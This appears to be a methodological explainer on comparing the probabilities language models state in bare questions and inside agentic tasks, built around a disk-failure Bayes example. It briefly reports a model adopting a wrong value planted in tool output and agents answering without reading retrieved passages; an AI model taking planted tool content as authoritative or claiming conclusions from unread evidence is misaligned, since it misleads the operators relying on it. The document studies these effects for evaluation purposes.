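# Testing whether language models give the same probabilities in bare questions and in agentic tasks

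## What is being compared

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. It can also answer questions about probabilities. If a doctor asks how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, for example, the model replies with a number. Developers now also build these models into agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and have to deal with uncertain evidence while pursuing some other goal. The tests examine whether a model gives the same probability in both settings.

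A *bare question* contains only the evidence and the question. An *embedded task* is a task of one or more steps in which the model encounters the same evidence while working towards some other goal. A *stated probability* is the number the model reports when asked, in either setting, how likely something is.

### One disk and one alarm

Suppose one in 100 disks in a data centre is failing. A monitor raises an alarm for 90% of the failing disks and 9% of the healthy ones. It raises an alarm for disk 17. How likely is disk 17 to be failing?

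Bayes' rule gives the answer. Take the share of all disks that are failing and set off the alarm, and divide it by the share that set off the alarm at all:

P(failing | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

This is the *posterior*, the probability of the claim after the evidence has come in. Most people expect something much higher. The figures come from a medical problem that Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, put to 160 gynaecologists, with breast cancer in place of the failing disk and a mammogram in place of the monitor. Sixty per cent of them answered 80% to 90%, and another 19% answered 1%. His remedy was to count cases. Of 1,000 disks, 10 are failing and 9 of those set off the alarm; of the 990 healthy disks, about 89 set it off too; so 9 alarms in 98 are real. (Language models have quite possibly met this problem in their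 training text, answer included, so a correct reply to the textbook version is weak evidence about what a model will do elsewhere.)

The same calculation is shorter in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the alarm, the odds of failure are 1 to 99. A failing disk is ten times as likely to raise an alarm as a healthy one (0.90 / 0.09), and this factor of 10 is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or 9.2% as before. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The *log-odds* of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the alarm raises them by ln 10 ≈ 2.303, from −4.595 to about −2.29. If a second monitor with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would add another 2.303 and bring the probability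 to about 50%.

Now suppose that a model correctly answers 9% to the bare question but answers 30% when it meets the alarm while acting as a maintenance agent. The gap in log-odds is about 1.47, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The agent's answer would be correct if it had seen further evidence that was 4.3 times as likely to come from a failing disk as from a healthy one, but it was given no such evidence.

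Whether this difference matters depends on how the probability is used. Suppose the company replaces every disk whose probability of failure is above 20%, which is sensible if leaving a failing disk in place costs four times as much as replacing a healthy one. It would then keep disk 17 at 9% but replace it at 30%. Over 1,000 disks, an agent that treats every alarm as a 30% chance of failure replaces all 98 disks with alarms, 89 of them needlessly. Leaving all 98 in place would have missed 9 failures, which cost as much as 36 needless replacements. The inflated probability therefore more than doubles the cost of handling the alarms, and an engineer who tested the model beforehand with only bare questions would not have seen the problem. A shift from 9% to 15% would not change the decision at this threshold, but it would at a threshold of 10%.

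### Why the two answers can differ

Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives some text and produces a request, for instance to read the error log of disk 17. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then receives the longer text and produces its next request. The cycle repeats until the job is done.

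All this text has to fit in the *context window*, the amount of text the model can take in at one time. The maintenance agent's window would hold the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the tools' output so far and everything the model has written, such as its decision an hour ago to replace disk 12. When the window is nearly full, some agents summarise its contents and continue from the summary, a process Anthropic calls compaction. A poor summary could leave out the monitor's 9% false-alarm rate. The agent would then lack evidence that the bare question contains, and could easily give a different answer.

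Even with all the evidence in place, a model's two answers can disagree because of how it produces text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how the model turns the entire input into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The model produces a figure such as "30%" in the same way as any other text. Nothing in this process requires it to look up a figure for disk 17 and copy it into both answers. Training may well bring the two answers closer, since a model that has learned Bayes' rule can apply it in either place, but nothing guarantees that they will agree.

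The model's own earlier words are part of that input, and they have a measurable effect. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case without committing to a number. They sampled five such pieces of reasoning per case and then drew several numerical answers after each. Roughly half of the variation in the answers about a single case went with which piece of reasoning came before. The evidence was identical throughout; only the model's own text differed. (The proportion does not tell how wide the variation was, so it could be half of something small.)

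In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) write p(y | x, ∅) for the probability of response y to question x in an empty context, and p(y | x, c) for its probability after context c has built up. In their experiments, GPT-5's stated positions on moral and safety questions shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate with another model, while its positions on political questions shifted by only 1.7% after research. These shifts are not necessarily errors, because the positions are opinions and the other model may have made good arguments. The disk is a clearer example because it has a correct answer. If the surrounding material has no bearing on disk 17, any change it causes in the probability is a *context effect* and a mistake.

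### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

Research on the "consistency" of language models compares several different pairs of things, and a result about one pair often says little about another.

The most important comparison here is between a bare report and an embedded report, which are two probabilities a model states for the same claim, on the same evidence, in different contexts. Existing studies show how to obtain each one. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) obtains bare reports by presenting only the evidence and the event, with no actions or payoffs, in a separate context. It asks five times and averages the replies. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) obtains embedded reports by pausing an agent in the middle of a search and asking how likely it is to answer correctly if it keeps searching, and how likely if it answers now. In the data centre,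 the equivalent test would pause the maintenance agent after the alarm and ask how likely disk 17 is to be failing.

Other studies compare a model's reported probability with its action. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) obtained seven models' confidence in future events and then had the models bet on those events at market odds. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and some did so less than half the time. This is only partly evidence about bare questions and agents, because the confidence came from the question in isolation and the bet came from a different prompt. An agent that answers 9% to the bare question and then replaces disk 17 may have had a probability of 30% inside the task and acted properly on it, or it may still have had a probability of 9% and ignored it. Only a report from inside the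 task can distinguish these cases, which need different fixes. The models in the betting study are also fairly old by now (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest). Smolin and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model, acted close to the thresholds in its instructions, while weaker models strayed further.

An early report and a later report from the same run should differ if evidence has arrived in between. The right probability for disk 17 is 1% before the alarm and 9.2% after it, so a model that answers 1% both times has made an error. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) states that the posterior after one piece of evidence serves as the starting probability for the next. Comparing the two reports therefore means checking whether the probability moved by the right amount. This comparison is easy to confuse with the one between bare and embedded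 reports, because an experimenter who asks a bare question at the outset and repeats it late in a long task has changed both the setting and the evidence. If the agent has meanwhile seen a log full of read errors, 30% may be a good answer.

Finally, a report can be compared with the truth. The usual standard is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if about 30% of the events to which it gives a probability of 30% happen, and likewise for every other probability. For agents, the event is often their own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) defines an agent's probability of success at a task given the information available when the question is asked, which may be only the task description or may include a half-finished attempt. It finds that agents are overconfident. Doing well on this comparison does not guarantee doing well on the others. In *Judged Useless,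 Queried Anyway*, the small model Qwen3-8B recognised 93.9% of the search results that annotators had labelled useless, but tool-using agents rarely turned such judgements into a decision to stop.

### Consistency, coherence and calibration

A model that answers 30% after every alarm, in both bare questions and agentic tasks, is consistent but badly calibrated, because only 9.2% of the disks that set off the alarm are failing.

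A model can be well calibrated in both settings and still give inconsistent answers. Suppose a model ignores the monitor in bare questions and answers 1% for every disk. It is calibrated, because 1% of all the disks are failing. In embedded tasks the same model uses the monitor correctly and answers 9.2% after an alarm and 0.1% after silence, so it is calibrated there too. Yet its two answers differ for every disk. To test consistency, the experimenter therefore has to compare the answers case by case. There is similar evidence from the related gap between what models report and how they act. Across their experiments, Pal and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between how well calibrated models were and how consistently they acted on their confidence.

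*Coherence* is agreement with the rules of probability, whether or not the numbers are accurate. A model that gives disk 17 a 30% chance of failing and an 80% chance of being healthy is incoherent, because the two don't add up to 100%. The model in the running example can answer 9% and 91% in the bare question and 30% and 70% in the task without breaking a rule in either conversation. The conflict appears only when someone compares the two conversations, which is why Filbry and colleagues test coherence both within a single chat and across separate ones.

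### Whether a model has beliefs at all

Whether the model in the disk example literally "believes" one thing and then another is disputed. *Inflationists* hold that language models have mental states of some kind, and *deflationists* deny it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sketches a moderate inflationism that allows such attributions where they are metaphysically undemanding. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute degrees of belief to models mean it literally, that the attribution is plausible, and that the evidence is inconclusive. They also doubt the measurements, because a stated probability is one random sample and could miss a model's degree of belief even if it had a definite one. Averaging many samples helps, but their spread depends on sampling settings that the user chooses.

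Smolin and Wilder use a more permissive definition, under which a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. For each case, they infer one number from a model's answers to some prompts and use it to predict the model's answers to others. The predictions are good for highly capable models. They concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

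Comparing a bare report with an embedded one does not require settling the dispute, because the test needs only the model's outputs. The answers 9% and 30% are in the text, and the company either replaces the disk or leaves it in place. The dispute does affect how to describe a gap. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is a fixed set of trained weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text in the context window. If beliefs belong to instances, the bare question and the maintenance task involve two different believers, and neither has contradicted itself. Both would still have the same evidence about disk 17, so the posterior would still be 9.2%.

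## Writing two versions that carry the same evidence

A model that answers 9% in one version of the disk problem and 30% in the other is inconsistent only if 9.2% is the right answer in both. A *matched pair* is a bare question and an embedded task written so that the same probability is correct in both. Matched pairs are harder to write than they look because the task brings in unintended evidence, such as who sent the agent and why it is looking at this disk in particular. That evidence can easily change the correct answer in the task, making a model look inconsistent when the pair is faulty.

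### What has to stay fixed

The two versions need the same claim, time horizon, background rate and evidence. Differences in the claim are easy to miss. A bare question may ask whether disk 17 "is failing" while the task asks whether it "needs replacing", which also depends on what a replacement costs. (The belief and action prompts of one card-game experiment make different assumptions in a similar way.)

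If the two versions cover different lengths of time, their right answers can differ by as much as the effects under study. Suppose the right probability that the disk will fail within 30 days is 9.2%. If the task instead asks whether it will fail before the next quarterly maintenance, 90 days away, and the monthly risk stays the same, the right probability is 1 − 0.908³, or about 25%, so a model that answers 9% to the first and 25% to the second is correct both times.

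Both versions also have to state the background rate. If the bare question leaves out the 1 in 100 failure rate, the model has to estimate one, and its estimate may well be different when the prompt mentions a data centre.

The evidence should preferably take the same form in both versions too. An agent tends to see a raw log, whereas someone writing a bare question is tempted to summarise it. For tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, the full sequence and the counts of heads and tails are equivalent evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models 64 tosses as either a sequence or counts, added new tosses, and worked out from the change in the answer how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. The correct figure is 64. Depending on the model, the old tosses were worth 20 to 53 as a sequence and 9 to 151 as counts. When a reasoning step first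 wrote the counts into the context, the figure was 58 to 67 for both forms. If one version contains a log and the other a tally, comparing them therefore tests both the model's consistency and its ability to read logs.

### When different answers are right

The maintenance agent does not necessarily see a random disk. Suppose the company sends it only disks that have already shown read errors, and 20% of those are failing. Of 1,000 such disks, 200 are failing and 180 of them set off the alarm; 800 are healthy and 72 of them set it off. The posterior is 180/252, or 71%. (This assumes that the monitor's error rates are the same for these disks as for any others.)

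An agent that answers 71% here and 9% to the bare question has done well. An experimenter who computed the posterior only once, from the bare question, would record a gap of 3.2 in log-odds, more than twice the gap between 9% and 30%, and wrongly attribute it to the model. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by computing the posterior separately for each version, using only the information that version gives the model. If the two posteriors differ, the experimenter can add the 20% to the bare question or let the agent draw disks at random.

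Selection can also lower the right answer. A tool might take ten readings of each disk and send the agent a single message if any of them is an alarm. If the readings err independently, a healthy disk triggers the message 61% of the time (1 − 0.91¹⁰) and a failing disk almost always does. The likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 1.6, and the posterior drops to 1.6%. The agent reads "alarm on disk 17" in all of these cases, but the right answer ranges from 1.6% to 71%.

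### One alarm, counted twice

Suppose the agent sees the alarm in two tools, a dashboard and a ticket, which both copy it from the same monitor. The second copy adds no evidence, so the posterior stays at 9.2%. An agent that counts both copies gets about 50%, which would be right if the alarms came from two independent monitors. The size of the error helps to identify double counting, because the agent's log-odds are too high by exactly the amount that one alarm adds.

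The agent can avoid the mistake only if it can find out that the two tools share a monitor. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two reports that agree on a claim with even odds of being true, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. The probability that the claim is true is 0.70 if the second report is a copy of the first, and about 0.845 if it is independent. The reports look the same in both cases, so any single answer is wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them. The right answer is therefore unsettled if the experimenter shows the agent two alarms without explaining where they come from.

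Reports can also be only partly independent. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) wrote problems with two sources and three reports from each, where every report was right 65% of the time, and varied the correlation between errors within a source. At a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report from the same source adds as much evidence as 0.53 of an independent report, and a third adds 0.18. The prompt gave all the numbers needed to calculate the posterior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but three of 5,952 answers, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three reports that only repeated one source the weight of 2.9 independent ones.

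An exploratory follow-up replaced some of these numbers with a verbal description of the dependence. Opus then matched the exact posterior in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. A verbal description doesn't determine an exact probability, so the drop is hardly the models' fault, but an agent's tools rarely supply a correlation coefficient either. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of news reports rose from one to three. They ignored a note that the copies had a single source, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did use such information.

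Telling the agent to count each source once can introduce errors instead of repairing the task. Shao and colleagues tested a similar instruction, which told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, and their mean squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044. Adding the instruction to only one version would also create a gap between the versions that the experimenter has to explain.

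### Source history, relays and timing

Two versions can also differ in how reliable a source has been, how many people passed a report on, and when things happened. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on such cues, using 500 invented scenarios in which the evidence leaves the truth uncertain. Each scenario produced 48 requests, each in its own context, so the model never saw its answer to one question while answering another.

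In the source-history test, two observers contradicted each other. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The test then swapped these track records, left everything else alone, and measured how much the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better track record. The relay test compared two messengers passing on one original record with two passing on separate records. The timing test varied when an event took place independently of where its report stood in the text. The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All columns after the first show changes in the model's choices, in percentage points.

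| Model | Identifies the better source (%) | Histories swapped | Separate instead of shared record | Later event | Report placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 58.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 75.0 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 35.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
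| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 42.3 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

Every model in the table can nearly always identify the source with the better record, but GPT-6 Sol always uses this information and Qwen3.8-27B never does. Checking that a model can identify a piece of evidence therefore does not show that the evidence affects its judgement. The last column shows that Qwen3.5-27B strongly favours whichever report comes last, so it could easily give different answers to two versions that contain the same reports in a different order.

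Restating the facts can also affect a model's answers. In one experiment, repeating the relevant facts in plain prose after the scenario raised the effect of swapping the histories on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. The restatement did not change the posterior, so two versions still count as matched if only one of them restates the facts. But a gap between them may come from the restatement rather than from the agent's task.

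These results are about choices and cannot be converted into probabilities. A shift from 51% to 49% reverses a choice, but a much larger shift from 95% to 55% does not. The disputed cases also had no set correct answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) provides older evidence on stated confidence, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models were given science questions with supporting evidence that always contained the correct answer. Both reported higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous one, and when it was recent than when it was old.

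### A ladder of versions

A full agent run differs from a bare question in so many ways that a gap between the model's probabilities in the two reveals little about its cause. Writing several intermediate versions, each adding one thing to the version before, is more informative.

| Version | What it adds in the disk example | What a change in the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Failure rate, monitor's error rates, alarm, question | Whether the model can solve the problem at all |
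| Role | "You are a maintenance agent" | Whether a job description moves the probability |
| Task instructions | Keep the data centre running; replace disks above 20% | Whether goals and costs move it |
| Evidence from a tool | The same alarm, as the output of a tool call | Whether the model weighs tool output differently |
| Evidence over several steps | Error rates in one step, the alarm three steps later | Whether it can combine scattered evidence |
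| Full agent run | The agent chooses its own tool calls | Whether the gap appears in actual use |

Even the second version requires a choice, because the role can go in the system message (the part of the input reserved for the operator's instructions) or in the user's message. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compares these placements in cases where instructions conflict. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model tested followed an operator's instruction less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message and labelled as the operator's. Moving the instruction also changed its position relative to the tool descriptions, so the experiment can't show which change caused the difference. An experimenter should pick one place for the role and keep it there in every later version.

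*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes a design that could be used for the tool version. The researchers put identical text either in the user's message or in the output of a tool call they had already written into the conversation. Because the model doesn't choose the call, the evidence is the same in every run.

The plain-text version has to be as prominent as the tool output, or an effect of prominence can look like special trust in tools. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's colour code and planted a wrong one. The model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool's output and in none of 22 when it appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages. A repeat four days later gave 7 of 24 against 0 of 24. But the two versions differed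 in the claim's position and prominence as well as its source. When Bronder announced both records in advance and placed them together in the final message, one as tool output and one as plain text, the model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials from the tool and 60 of 60 from the text. These results concern one model, one artificial task, and choices between codes. Tool labels may still matter elsewhere. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the claimed source of a message changes its weight even when nothing in the conversation authenticates it.

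An experimenter can spread evidence over several steps using the method of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which cuts a complete instruction into pieces and reveals them turn by turn. Similarly, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) supplies one medical finding per turn and lets the model either wait or give a diagnosis. The control is a single message containing all the evidence. For conversations in which a requirement changes, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) uses a single message containing the requirements in force at the end.

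In a full run the agent decides what to look at, so the experimenter no longer controls the evidence. *KlinikeBench* (2026) compares 333 diagnostic tasks in two forms, one with the patient's full intake information in a single message and one where the model must conduct the consultation. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% correct to 29.4% in the interactive form, whereas GPT-5.4 gained 12.9 points. As the paper acknowledges, this comparison also tests how well a model gathers evidence. To compare probabilities on the same evidence, the experimenter can copy everything the agent saw about disk 17 into a new bare question after the run, compute the posterior for that evidence, and compare the answers.

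### Invented cases and real ones

In an invented case, the experimenter sets the rates and can compute the posterior exactly. The model must not know the answer from another source, which is easy to check. Bara asked a model to guess the revenue of his fictional companies from their names alone, and the guesses correlated with the true figures at 0.165, below the limit of 0.20 he had set in advance.

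Invented cases are tidier than the material agents handle at work. Zhang and colleagues wrote 80 of their scenarios in more natural prose. GPT-6 Sol still followed source history every time in these, but the effect of text order on Qwen3.5-27B shrank from 43.7 to 31.9 points. The direction of an effect probably carries over to realistic material more reliably than its size.

Real cases have no known posterior. The experimenter can still see that two answers to the same evidence differ, but a single case does not show which one is wrong. Many cases with recorded outcomes can. Let q be the stated probability, b the unknown posterior, and Y the outcome (1 if the disk was failing, 0 if not). Shao and colleagues use the identity

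E[(q − Y)²] = b(1 − b) + (q − b)².

The left side is the expected Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The term b(1 − b) is the same for both versions, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The version with the lower average score is therefore closer to the posterior. If the posterior is 9.2%, answering 30% instead of 9.2% raises the expected score by about 0.043 per disk. Because individual outcomes are noisy, it would take roughly 70 disks for that difference to stand three standard errors above zero, and far more for smaller gaps.

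### Checking a pair for unintended differences

- Print everything the model receives in each version, including the system message and the tool descriptions, and compare the two texts line by line. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) provides a notation for laying out an agent's context message by message.
- Give each version to a different person and have both compute the posterior without seeing the other text. If they disagree, find out why before running any model.
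- Ask how this disk came to the agent's attention, and whether the tool would have reported a reading without an alarm.
- Trace every report back to its origin. Where two reports share one, state it in the task.
- Keep the dates, the order of the evidence and any information about the reliability of sources the same.
- Use the same answer format. When Shao and colleagues reran their test with a sentence forbidding visible reasoning, Haiku's exact matches fell from 375 to 75 of 998. (The rerun also took place later, so the sentence may not be the only cause.)
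- Put each question in a fresh context. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares ratings that models gave when they answered several questions in one session with ratings from separate sessions. Of 130 comparisons, 72% showed a significant difference, and no model moved in a consistent direction.
- After a full run, read the log to see whether the agent opened the evidence. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites tool-call records in which agents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved.
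- Paste the evidence from the task, word for word, into a new bare question. If the gap disappears, it came from the way the original bare question presented the evidence.

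## Asking for the probability in both versions and measuring the difference

The experimenter gets a probability from each version of a matched pair, subtracts one from the other, and decides whether chance could explain the difference. How the experimenter asks for the probability matters at least as much as the arithmetic, because some common methods do not measure the probability of failure.

### Five ways to obtain a probability

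The table shows how five methods apply to disk 17. The *activations* in its last row are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing text.

| Method | What the experimenter does | What it measures | When it is unavailable or unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Asks for the probability that disk 17 is failing | The number the model writes when asked | Nearly always available |
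| Verbal scale | Offers options from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | A rough ranking of cases | Too coarse for a difference in log-odds |
| Token probability | Reads how likely the model is to write "yes", or "30", as its next token | The chance of that wording after that exact text | Many developers withhold these figures or release only a few |
| Share of repeated samples | Asks "Is disk 17 failing?" many times and counts the yeses | How often the model chooses each answer | Expensive, and uninformative if the answer never varies |
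| Classifier on activations | Trains a small classifier to predict failure from the activations | Information that a classifier can recover from inside the model | Requires access to the model's internals |

Asking the model to state a number is the best default. For the strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance they got from all of a model's other responses together, though it recovered much less for weak models. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) also notes that asking directly needs no access to the model's internals and lets the model reason before giving a number.

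Whether to let it reason is a real choice here. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe a patient and request exactly two lines, a probability for "No" and one for "Yes", with no extra text. Smolin and Wilder tell the model to give its reasoning first. An agent that has been treating the alarm as a 30% chance of failure might, if told to reason, redo the Bayes calculation on the spot and answer 9%. The gap would then disappear from the measurement while remaining in the agent's work. Asking both ways shows whether this happens. (Many current models reason before they write a visible reply, so a ban on extra text doesn't guarantee an unreasoned answer.)

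Stated probabilities are also coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly stated their confidence in their own answers as multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Estimates for failing disks may not be that high, but they could be rounded the same way. If the model rounds 9.2% down to 5% in one version and up to 10% in the other, rounding alone creates a difference of 0.75 in log-odds, about half the difference between 9% and 30%. Asking for one decimal place in both versions may help.

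A verbal scale makes this worse. Smolin and Wilder offer five options, and a model could reasonably describe both 9% and 30% as "Somewhat unlikely". They also ask models to choose among five numerical ranges. For kidney disease, the highest range starts at 29.72%, so an answer could rise from 30% to 90% and stay in the same range. The words also have no fixed numerical meanings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". An experimenter who wants to turn words into probabilities would have to collect these numbers from every model in the test.

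### What token probabilities do and do not show

If a model gives the token "yes" a probability of 2% after the question "Is disk 17 failing?", it has a 2% chance of writing "yes". This is separate from the model's estimate of the chance that the disk is failing. A model that estimates a 9% chance of failure should still answer "no" almost every time.

The tokens of a stated number are more useful. After the words "The probability in per cent is", the token probabilities show how often the model would write 9, 10 or 30, so a single pass can replace many samples. Some models write numbers digit by digit, and *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes how to calculate the probability of the whole number. The probability of "30" is the probability of "3" times the probability of "0" after "3", and "9" counts as nine only if the model stops there, since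 it might be starting to write "90". The same paper discards any case in which the visible tokens account for less than 90% of the total probability. This check matters because developers restrict which token probabilities they release. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only for text the model had written. If the model reasons before it answers, the distribution holds only for that one piece of reasoning.

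These figures are easy to misread, as an early and much-discussed kind of comparison shows. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave models the same statistics in two formats. In one example, they gave Llama-3.3-70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards. These rates imply that a hospital worker called Sam has about a 15% chance of burnout and an 11% chance of anxiety. When asked a multiple-choice question about the probability of anxiety, the model gave the 11% option a probability of 99.96%. The researchers then began a reply with "Sam is most likely to suffer from", and the model gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%.

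The model made a mistake, because burnout is more likely. But the sentence calls for the single most likely condition, so even an ideal model would put nearly 100% on "burnout". The 99.08% therefore doesn't show that the model thought Sam was almost certainly anxious, and it shouldn't be compared with 15%. In the coin problems from the same work, when the text mentioned an earlier flip, most models still answered the multiple-choice questions correctly but became much worse at completing the text with the most likely outcome. A context effect can therefore appear in one format and not in another. An experimenter who takes a stated number from the bare question and a token probability from the task can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the format.

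Even with one format, token probabilities depend heavily on the words just before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models' answers to factual questions and remeasured each answer's token probability after different prompts. For the same questions and answers, the average was 0.149 after a plain question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Most of the shift in their comparisons came from the instruction in the prompt. When the baseline prompt also told the model to give only a short guess, the shift in calibration error fell from 0.287 to 0.113. A bare question and an agent's task always differ in the text before the answer, so anyone comparing token probabilities should at least end both versions with the same instruction.

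Models may also give some probability to tokens outside the expected answers. In one set of Mondal and colleagues' scenarios, Mistral-Small-24B gave these tokens an average of 25%, because it often started with asterisks to put the answer in bold. Rescaling the remaining 75% to add up to 100% hides this, and formatting could easily differ between a chat and an agent's log.

There is only a little evidence on how closely the two methods agree for newer models. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds similar trends with stated and token probabilities, but more scatter with token probabilities. On 30 difficult science questions with GPT-5.2, its estimated coefficient had a median of about 1.06 from stated probabilities and 0.80 from token probabilities.

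### Counting answers and reading activations

Asking a yes-or-no question repeatedly also confuses the answer a model chooses with the probability it estimates. A model that puts the probability of failure at 9% in the bare question and 30% in the task could answer "no" every time in both, so the counts would match even though the probabilities differ. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name one destination for travellers from a particular airport and got only two different destinations. Asking once for a whole distribution produced 35.

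Even if a model did answer "yes" 9% of the time, it would take about 200 answers to measure that rate with a standard error of two percentage points. It is usually much better to ask the model to state a probability several times and average the replies.

A classifier on activations can reveal information that the model doesn't report. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models chains of arithmetic problems, sometimes with a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to detect these errors. The probe scored a randomly chosen corrupted conversation higher than a randomly chosen clean one over 98% of the time. But the models' reported confidence took only two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both.

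Yet the same probe could not predict whether a planted error would spoil a final answer that the model otherwise got right. At that it did no better than a coin toss. Replacing the wrong number in the conversation made the probe fire far less often but didn't make the models more accurate. The probe had found information that the models perhaps did not use. (The models had at most 8 billion parameters and solved fewer than a third of the clean problems, so larger ones may behave differently.)

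For disk 17, a probe might similarly detect that the agent has read the alarm without showing what probability the agent would give or act on. Yamin and colleagues also object that training a probe requires labeled examples, which bring in outside information and make it hard to treat the output as the model's own belief. A probe trained on bare questions may also fail in a long agentic task simply because the activations there are different, so the experimenter would have to check its accuracy in each setting before comparing its outputs.

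### Asking in the middle of a task

Asking for a probability in the middle of a task may change how the agent does the rest of it. If the experimenter asks the maintenance agent how likely disk 17 is to be failing, the question and the reply stay in the context window. The agent may treat the question as a hint that the disk deserves attention, or it may act consistently with the number it has just written, because later text tends to agree with earlier text. Yamin and colleagues note that asking people about their beliefs can also affect what they do next. They avoid this with language models by asking about beliefs and actions in separate contexts.

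A fresh context would leave out the task, though, and the task is the point of an embedded report. The solution is a *branch*, a copy of the conversation that continues separately:

1. Run the maintenance task until the alarm for disk 17 has arrived and the agent has not yet acted on it.
2. Save the whole context at that point, including the system message, the tool descriptions, the tools' output and the agent's own text.
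3. Make a copy and add the probability question at the end, in the same words as in the bare version.
4. Collect the answer without carrying out any tool call the copy requests, so that it can't order a replacement disk. Leave the tool descriptions in place, because removing them would change the context.
5. Discard the copy and make a new one from the saved context for every further answer, so that no answer affects the next.
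6. Let the original task continue from the saved point as though nobody had asked.

The copy may try to carry on with its job instead of answering. Smolin and Wilder's prompts for the social deduction game Werewolf include a note that the question does not necessarily call for a next move in the game. A similar note would suit the data centre, provided that the bare version includes it too.

Asking in a branch keeps the question from affecting the original task, but the question can still affect the answer. The agent may not have worked out a probability for disk 17 until it was asked. The branch shows what the model reports in that context, which is what the comparison requires, but it doesn't prove that the agent was relying on this number beforehand. A branch can also be an incomplete copy. For example, it lacks the original agent's reasoning if the developer hides that reasoning and the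 interface doesn't carry it over.

### How much the preceding text matters

Answers drawn from the same branch point share everything the agent has written so far. Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's answers to one case was associated with the reasoning that came before them. They used 30 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they drew five answers after each of five pieces of reasoning, or prefixes, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each area.

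The share of the variance within a case that goes with the prefix is called the *intraclass correlation*. It was typically around 0.5.

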